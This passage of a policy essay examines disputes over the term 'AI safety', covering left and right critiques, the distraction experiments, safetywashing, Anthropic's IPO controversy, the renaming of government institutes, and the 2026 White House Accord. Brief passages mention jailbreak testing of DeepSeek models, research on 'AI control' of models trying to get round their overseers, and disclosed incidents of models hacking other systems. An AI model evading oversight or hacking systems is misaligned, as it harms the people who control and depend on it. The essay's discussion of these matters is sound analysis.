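Chen drew on *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors. They studied how university groups, funders, online forums and prize competitions built the field, and warned that it could become a monoculture. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, draws on their study and traces the field's outlook to cybernetics and transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Most new fields recruit students and award prizes, but the worry about monoculture is more serious here because a few donors have paid for so much of the work, which gives young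 researchers little reason to ask whether extinction is the right problem.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the idea that two camps have split. In *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical* (2023), she pointed out that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that research on the harms of automated systems was never part of the AI safety movement. She thinks the word "schism" makes fantasies about all-powerful machines look like one side of a scholarly debate. Roytburg and Miller found that the two communities have separate origins, which supports her account of the history but doesn't settle whose worries are better founded.

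The harshest account comes from the 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that the language of safety and of benefiting humanity helps developers evade accountability as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at almost any task. Gebru and Torres say that seven ideologies, whose initials form the word TESCREAL, drive the race to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. The seven include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

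Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the ancestry, an idea with objectionable origins can still be true. The bundle also doesn't lead to one policy, since Yudkowsky comes from the same milieu and wants development to stop. Gebru and Torres make a better argument from engineering. They say nobody can test a system for safety without knowing what it is for, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Dobbe reached much the same conclusion from safety science.

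Wang is less hostile to the word "safety". He calls it a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different groups to share without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties, so a model could meet one standard without meeting the other. He argues that people who speak of humanity's safety can avoid saying which people they mean, and he wants the question "safety for whom?" to stay open.

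### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that when a possible disaster is big enough, even a low probability justifies serious attention. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion does harm. Alex Hanna and Bender had argued in *Scientific American* that it does, and asked readers to focus on AI's real harms instead.

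Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

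One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

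The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would fall. The 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

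One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

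This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants saw the headlines once and answered straight away. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written by a defender of work on existential risk, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

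The experiments can't show whether concern about some dangers takes money or lawmakers' time away from others. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both bioweapons and housing discrimination, and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. To measure this crowding out, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and staff time from before 2023, when extinction became a popular subject, until well after.

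The evidence from legislation is mixed. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act each dealt with both catastrophe and discrimination, but the FRONTIER Act kept only the rules on frontier models from a much broader draft. Concern about catastrophe could have crowded out present harms, or legislators could have narrowed the bill simply because a shorter one is easier to pass.

Campaigners who worry most about catastrophe may also have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They say warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. If so, people who want rules against catastrophe need to keep the public aware of everyday harm.

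### Safetywashing

Critics also say that companies benefit from the word. Safetywashing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting something as progress on safety when it is not. For example, a company might advertise an improvement in a model's general abilities as a safety improvement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, presented a way to detect this.

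They gave dozens of language models a range of ordinary tests, such as questions on general knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into a single capability score for each model. Then they checked how closely that score tracked the same models' results on tests that researchers use to measure safety. Their measure was a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two lists:

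$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two lists. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. Those two each move by one place, so the sum of the squares is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A safety test with a correlation that high mostly measures how capable a model is, so companies could expect to improve their results on it by making their models more capable, which they were going to do anyway.

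Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests, including well-known ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, were closely tied to a model's capability. Scores on tests for social bias and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were much less so. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

A test can correlate highly with capability and still be relevant to safety. A self-driving car that sees better is both more capable and less likely to hit somebody. Ren and colleagues argue that such gains need no special safety effort, so a company shouldn't claim credit for making one. Their result on bias also helps the critics on the left, although it comes from an organisation best known for warning about extinction. If bias doesn't shrink as models improve, somebody has to work on it deliberately.

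Companies can also safetywash in prose, which correlations would not detect. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025: 38 updates on policies and similar matters, 28 opinion pieces, and nine help or research pages. They searched each site for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and started from the top 25 results for each company. They used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading used to identify what a text assumes and whom it puts in charge.

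They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, governments, civil society and users, but rarely said who would answer for a harm that had already happened. Google recommended "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability for AI systems". Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". OpenAI wrote that there was a limit to what it could learn in a laboratory, and used this to justify releasing models gradually and correcting them afterwards. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft, though regulators in those industries can shut down a plant or ground a plane.

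The passage on liability is the best evidence that a company's talk of safety can serve its interests. The documents don't support the claim that this talk distracts from present harms, because De and colleagues found the companies writing about bias and misinformation as well as bioweapons. Some of their other interpretations would be hard to disprove, because if a company strengthens its position both by resisting oversight and by asking for it, no document could count against the theory. For example, Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic, and De and colleagues interpret even this as a way for Google to keep its authority over everything else.

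### Risk thresholds in defense

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a looser meaning of "safety" could get people killed. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should only estimate a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of daily life.

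Engineers translate such limits into requirements for equipment. On one common four-grade scale, a protective system of the lowest grade may fail 1% to 10% of the times operators need it, and one of the highest grade no more than 0.01%.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies' proposed safety claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no numbers and do not define a catastrophe. They call this redefinition of safety "safety revisionism" and show how it has affected other technical terms. In older industries, society first sets a limit, and a safety case then provides evidence that a system stays within it. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to help set the target. "Red-teaming" in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas AI developers use the term for prompting a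 model until it produces something harmful.

An officer who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets a military standard when it doesn't. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the Defense Department's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models, but it tested their general capabilities instead of following established safety practice. Its successor was a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

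They trace Vice President Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing about safety" to the word's new meaning. In the same speech, Vance called for reliable power plants, which depend heavily on safety engineering. In their view, people can mock safety more easily once the word has lost its connection to that kind of engineering.

Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about the vocabulary than about its consequences. They name no weapon that the military approved because of a misleading safety case. They also blame AI companies and safety organisations for using an arms race with China to excuse weak standards, but the military has also pushed for quick adoption of AI. In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic objected on grounds of reliability, as Starr might have done. Still, agencies were already using Claude, and no public body had decided how often it could fail. In one way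 this is worse than setting a low threshold, because without a threshold no system can be found to fall short.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, some of the people most worried about catastrophe accused the company of misusing the word "safety". *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build" it. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

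The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers hold conflicting views. Torres signed, and so did Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded and belongs to the movement Torres has spent years attacking. Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Some signers have business interests. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

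The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the center charged that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that in February 2026 it dropped the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

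The second charge is the easiest to check and the most damaging, because a promise to pause only matters when keeping it would set the company back. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less fair, since news outlets reported the change. Anthropic has a mixed record on lobbying, having sought a weaker SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Its defence relied partly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had loosened in February. On the morning the shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start,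 according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Neither remark gives a reason for a company to build what it fears. Amodei's reason is the same one he gives for opposing a pause, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The signers evidently don't think this excuses a race.

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale can't show whether investors bought because of Anthropic's safety branding or in spite of it. In its filing, the company warned them that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but the Defense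 Department had already blacklisted Anthropic.

The statement supports the claim that safety talk helps a company, but not the claim that it distracts from present harms, and its first sentence assumes that loss of control is a serious concern. Khlaaf criticised the same change to Anthropic's policy for nearly the opposite reason. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first safety policy the company had worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about everyday errors by chatbots. She too thinks it had only a "veneer of safety", but she could still object to a company that did everything the Center for AI Safety wants.

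### Left and right

David Sacks and the editors of *Nature* have both accused people who warn about AI catastrophe of fearmongering. Critics on the left and right are also suspicious of effective altruists and their donors, and believe that large companies profit from rules they helped to write. The November statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" is close to what Sacks calls regulatory capture. Anthropic's supporters also come from more than one side of this argument. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks attacked it in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

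They disagree about what to do. Sacks wants the government to leave most AI development to the market. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set numerical limits on risk and developers to prove that their systems meet them, a far heavier burden than anything Amodei has proposed. Wang suggests banning some uses of AI, as Europe has, and passing stronger employment laws. Chen wants people to be able to challenge the collection of data itself. Cruz may have cited Chen, but he would oppose nearly every law that Chen might like, and he would probably describe laws about bias as censorship.

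Some groups have tried to cooperate anyway. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include a union institute of the AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. Unions whose members' jobs are at stake evidently didn't think that joining people who fear extinction would distract from present harms. But a declaration is easier to agree on than a bill, which would require these groups to choose between remedies.

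Left and right may be most likely to strike a bargain over liability. Sacks already prefers it to government approval. De and colleagues argue that the companies' documents don't make anyone answerable for harm after it happens. A court can do that, whether the harm is a wrongful rejection by a hiring tool or a break-in by an AI agent. The two sides would still disagree about which injuries count.

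## What happened when governments stopped using the word?

In February 2025 the British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and the American government did the same in June. The renamings offer a rough test of the charge that "safety" was only a pretext for controlling speech or for some other aim. If the charge was right, an institute should have had little left to do once its government dropped the word and rejected the aim. If "safety" named a technical task, the institute's staff should have continued that work.

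The test is rough because ministers changed the institutes' instructions as well as their names. An institute could also lose one task and keep another, which would suggest that "safety" had covered both.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the US government's new wording at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". Later he said that building power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future.

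Vance repeated the charges about competition and speech. He said, without naming a company, that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also complained about European rules against "so-called misinformation" and recalled the image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

He still wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but he distinguished between keeping a predator away from a child and keeping an adult away from an opinion. Near the end he acknowledged that not all concerns about safety should be dismissed. He also promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and an institute that tests models for misuse would help with that.

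Free-market groups approved of what they saw as a change of direction. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" after the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea, which had focused on safety.

The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain did not sign either. *US Vice President JD Vance challenges Europe's 'excessive regulation' of AI* (De Ruiter, 2025) reported that more than 60 countries did sign, including China. The declaration called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", three adjectives that also appear in the title of Biden's executive order. It also mentioned gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability, so an American official could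 have objected to the declaration without objecting to safety.

The international AI summits began dropping "safety" from their titles before Trump returned to office. The first, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit, but the second, in May 2024, was the AI Seoul Summit. France chose "Action" for the third, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. A summit could still deal with safety without the word in its title. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish the frameworks that SB 53 and the European code of practice later built on.

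### Britain's AI Security Institute

Three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

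Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak said when he founded it in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. But Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". If he was right, the institute announced a broad concept of safety but mostly worked with a narrow one, a habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini noticed among researchers. In that case, Kyle could drop bias from the remit without disrupting most of the staff's work.

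Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems. Albergotti had recommended this division of labour a year earlier, in his comparison to OSHA. These programmes may have less money and attention than the institute, and Kyle gave no figures for either.

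His letter also shows a weakness of the new name. "Security" suggests an attacker, but Kyle, citing the International AI Safety Report, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said that Britain should not ignore them. Loss of control, the danger that gave AI safety its name, therefore stayed in the institute's remit, although "security" doesn't obviously cover it.

The institute also took on work outside safety in the narrow sense. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study problems such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also listed fraud among its concerns. These crimes are serious, but they are not catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic. Kyle kept the harms that hardly anyone in British politics defends and removed the subjects on which people disagree about what counts as harm.

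Critics of the renaming thought this was a real loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected more to the renamed institute's plan to work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It warned that frontier models have vulnerabilities that endanger national security when armed forces rely on them.

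The institute's later work mostly bears out Kyle's promise. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is the oldest sense of "AI safety". The institute was spending more on this research after it dropped the word "safety" than before.

The institute also kept studying persuasion. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published an experiment in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study dealt with misinformation, but it measured an effect and did not propose removing any content, so the institute could apparently research how models influence public opinion while leaving freedom of speech alone.

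### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute nearly lost its staff before it was renamed. In February 2025 the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and Axios (2025) reported that the institute was among its targets. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new, so the threatened cuts are weak evidence of hostility to safety work in particular. Its employees had also not been invited to Paris, which is stronger evidence. Meanwhile, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said they understood AI.

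In early March NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists working with it. It told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. The new terms gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" instead. NIST's own 2023 framework had listed safety and fairness as separate qualities, but Harris had joined them under one word, and her opponents now also grouped them together when they removed both.

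Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that his predecessors had used national security, rather than safety, as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. He gave no example, and two sentences later he promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

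He also said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit them because it relied on voluntary agreements and guidance, as CAISI does.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". It would still write guidelines, make agreements with developers and evaluate their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's list omitted loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen, which had been part of the reason for having an AI Safety Institute.

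The new duties mostly concerned foreign competition. CAISI was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and check them for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It was also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure "US dominance" of international standards. Engineers who test models for bioweapons knowledge have no special qualification for trade diplomacy, and a body that promotes an industry may find it awkward to publish bad news about that industry.

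Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, think these additions reveal the purpose of the change. They argue that security is easier to measure than safety but potentially narrow, while "safety" implies a wider commitment to minimise harm and account for long-term risks. They also note that OpenAI had asked the White House in March to turn the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. Lutnick's statement made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact". The similarity suggests that OpenAI's request may have influenced the change, though the old institute had also been a point of contact for industry.

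Carvão and colleagues argued that the government had ignored the public, citing their analysis of 10,068 comments from people and organisations on the forthcoming AI Action Plan. They classed 41% of Big Tech submissions as favouring faster development, while nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. People who write to the government about AI policy are an unusual group, so these figures reflect organised opinion rather than the views of the general public.

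CAISI's publications support both descriptions. In late 2024, the old institute and its British partner tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release for their abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software. CAISI continued to work with both companies. Its first prominent report, in September 2025, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI's testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This kind of safeguard testing would also have suited an AI Safety Institute, while the choice of a Chinese company suited the new mandate.

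The testers also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the American models. The centre, whose founding statement had denounced censorship, was now scoring models on the political content of their answers. The administration could say that it was exposing foreign propaganda without restricting Americans' speech, though Harris could have said much the same about her remarks at Bletchley on Russian disinformation.

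### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk management framework. Cruz had singled out almost exactly the same three subjects in the international report eight months earlier.

The plan kept most of the rest of the safety agenda and added to it in places. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), resistance to hostile inputs, and "AI control", safety researchers' term for methods of keeping a model in check even if it is trying to get round its overseers. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, continuing a policy from section 4 of Biden's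 order.

The Trump administration's choices about what to keep are some of the best evidence of what "safety" had meant to the Biden administration. Trump's advisers had strong reason to remove anything they thought was a cover for left-wing policy. They removed the material on misinformation, diversity and climate, and kept most of the work on weapons and control. Critics were therefore right that federal AI policy had included a social programme as well as a technical one, but even people who disliked the social programme and the word "safety" evidently thought the technical one was worth keeping.

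The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024, also dropped the word, though with less publicity. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several member institutes, including those of Japan and Canada, kept "safety" in their own names. The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the acronym CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

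At the end of May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises it. According to The National (2026), the new name was meant "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include promoting innovation and adoption, and to fit the Action Plan. The consortium's six task groups are to work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Its membership had grown from about 200 to about 280, but FedScoop reported that it had been unclear what the members were doing, so there is little known earlier work to compare with what the renamed consortium does.

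| Body | Work that continued | Work that officials dropped | Work they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks; research on loss of control and persuasion | Bias, now with other programmes | Criminal misuse, including child abuse images |
| The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Voluntary agreements; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" as aims for partners | Foreign models, foreign regulation, US dominance of standards |
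| NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, renamed in 2026 | Measurement and evaluation | No specific task announced | Innovation and adoption |

### "Super Intelligence"

By June 2026 the Trump administration was asking for more access to frontier models. On 2 June Trump signed an order with "Innovation and Security" in its title (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences. Under the order, the government also asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pre-release testing was the central activity of the old AI Safety Institute.

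On 29 September Trump went further and ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order defines SI as whatever American law already defines as AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

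Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Before signing the order, he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

Unlike the institutes' renamings, Trump's rebranding of artificial intelligence as "superintelligence" changed only the word, and it mostly caused confusion. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied, but that several departments were using both terms. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed for its Office of Science had "AI" in their descriptions. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial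 intelligence".

The new name makes it less clear what a ban on superintelligence would cover. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and Senator Sanders wants to ban such systems. The federal government uses "super intelligence" broadly enough to include spam filters. Any bill would define its terms, which limits the problem, but a voter who hears both Sanders and the White House could reasonably wonder what he wants to ban. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would not adopt "SI" except for frontier models close to the high bar the word implies.

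Trump's comments suggest that he hears a warning in it as well as a boast. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

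1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

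Everything in the first layer is AI safety in the narrow sense. "Alignment" is the safety researchers' own term. The clause about hacking follows incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

In July 2023, seven companies made a set of promises to President Biden, including four of the six that later signed Trump's accord. They agreed to outside testing for biological and cyber risks, and also to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to research bias, discrimination and privacy. Trump's accord includes nothing on marking content or on bias, discrimination and privacy research. Although the party in power and the vocabulary had both changed, the accord is stricter on catastrophic risk, the part that critics had called a pretext. It covers independent auditors and board committees, which the 2023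 promises did not.

The accord is stricter only on paper so far, because it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described the measures as commitments to "AI safety practices", using the word that the accord's title omits.

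The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after officials met the six companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team "to monitor model safety", hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and a company could meet the internal team requirement by renaming an existing team.

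Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that met the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department. The White House used the phrase "model safety" in its statement less than two years after Vance had declined to discuss the subject in Paris. Presumably officials found no other word as convenient for what they wanted the teams to monitor.

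### The division among conservatives

Republicans were always divided over whether "safety" was a trick. The free-market groups that applauded Vance mostly want fewer rules for business. Populist conservatives distrust AI companies at least as much as they distrust regulators, and several have backed rules that Sacks opposes.

Their first large quarrel was over the ten-year ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Cruz and led the move to strike the ban from the budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would have voted against the House version if she had known the ban was in it. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, Greene objected to taking power away from the states, and neither was mainly worried about runaway AI.

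Others took up the narrower concern. In September 2025 Senator Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. A month later Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably". By the autumn of 2026 Mike Rogers was saying that development must slow down, and Representative Maloy of Utah was backing the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the serious bills in Congress. Her office and those of her Democratic colleagues promoted it as "AI safety legislation".

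Conservatives on both sides start from a similar complaint, that large technology companies have suppressed conservative opinions. Cruz proposes to deny the government any power it could use to pressure the companies. Hawley and Bannon prefer to control the companies themselves, which they blame for the suppression. Someone who takes that view has little reason to regard a safety law as a favor to Anthropic or Google, especially if the companies dislike it.

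In his Paris speech, Vance warned both of regulation that would paralyse the industry and of AI "dominated by massive players" who might use it to control what people think. He also promised American workers a say in the administration's policy decisions.

Nearly every faction still approves of the term "child safety". Vance made an exception for it in Paris, and Kyle assigned a team to it. When Trump asked in December 2025 for a federal law to override state rules on AI, he exempted child safety. Anthropic's draft bill has the same exemption. People evidently don't object to the word "safety" when they agree on the harm and on whom the rule protects.

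### Voters and wording

Politicians are more divided than voters are. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development.

Gallup's result shows that the word "safety" doesn't drive most Republicans away. It doesn't show that the word attracts them, because the question also mentioned data security, which might have won them over by itself. In the German and American opinion study that predicted Republicans would accept content moderation in the name of safety, people in both countries supported accuracy and safety more strongly than fairness as goals for AI systems. That preference is also limited evidence of the word's effect, because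 safety and fairness are different goals rather than two names for the same goal.

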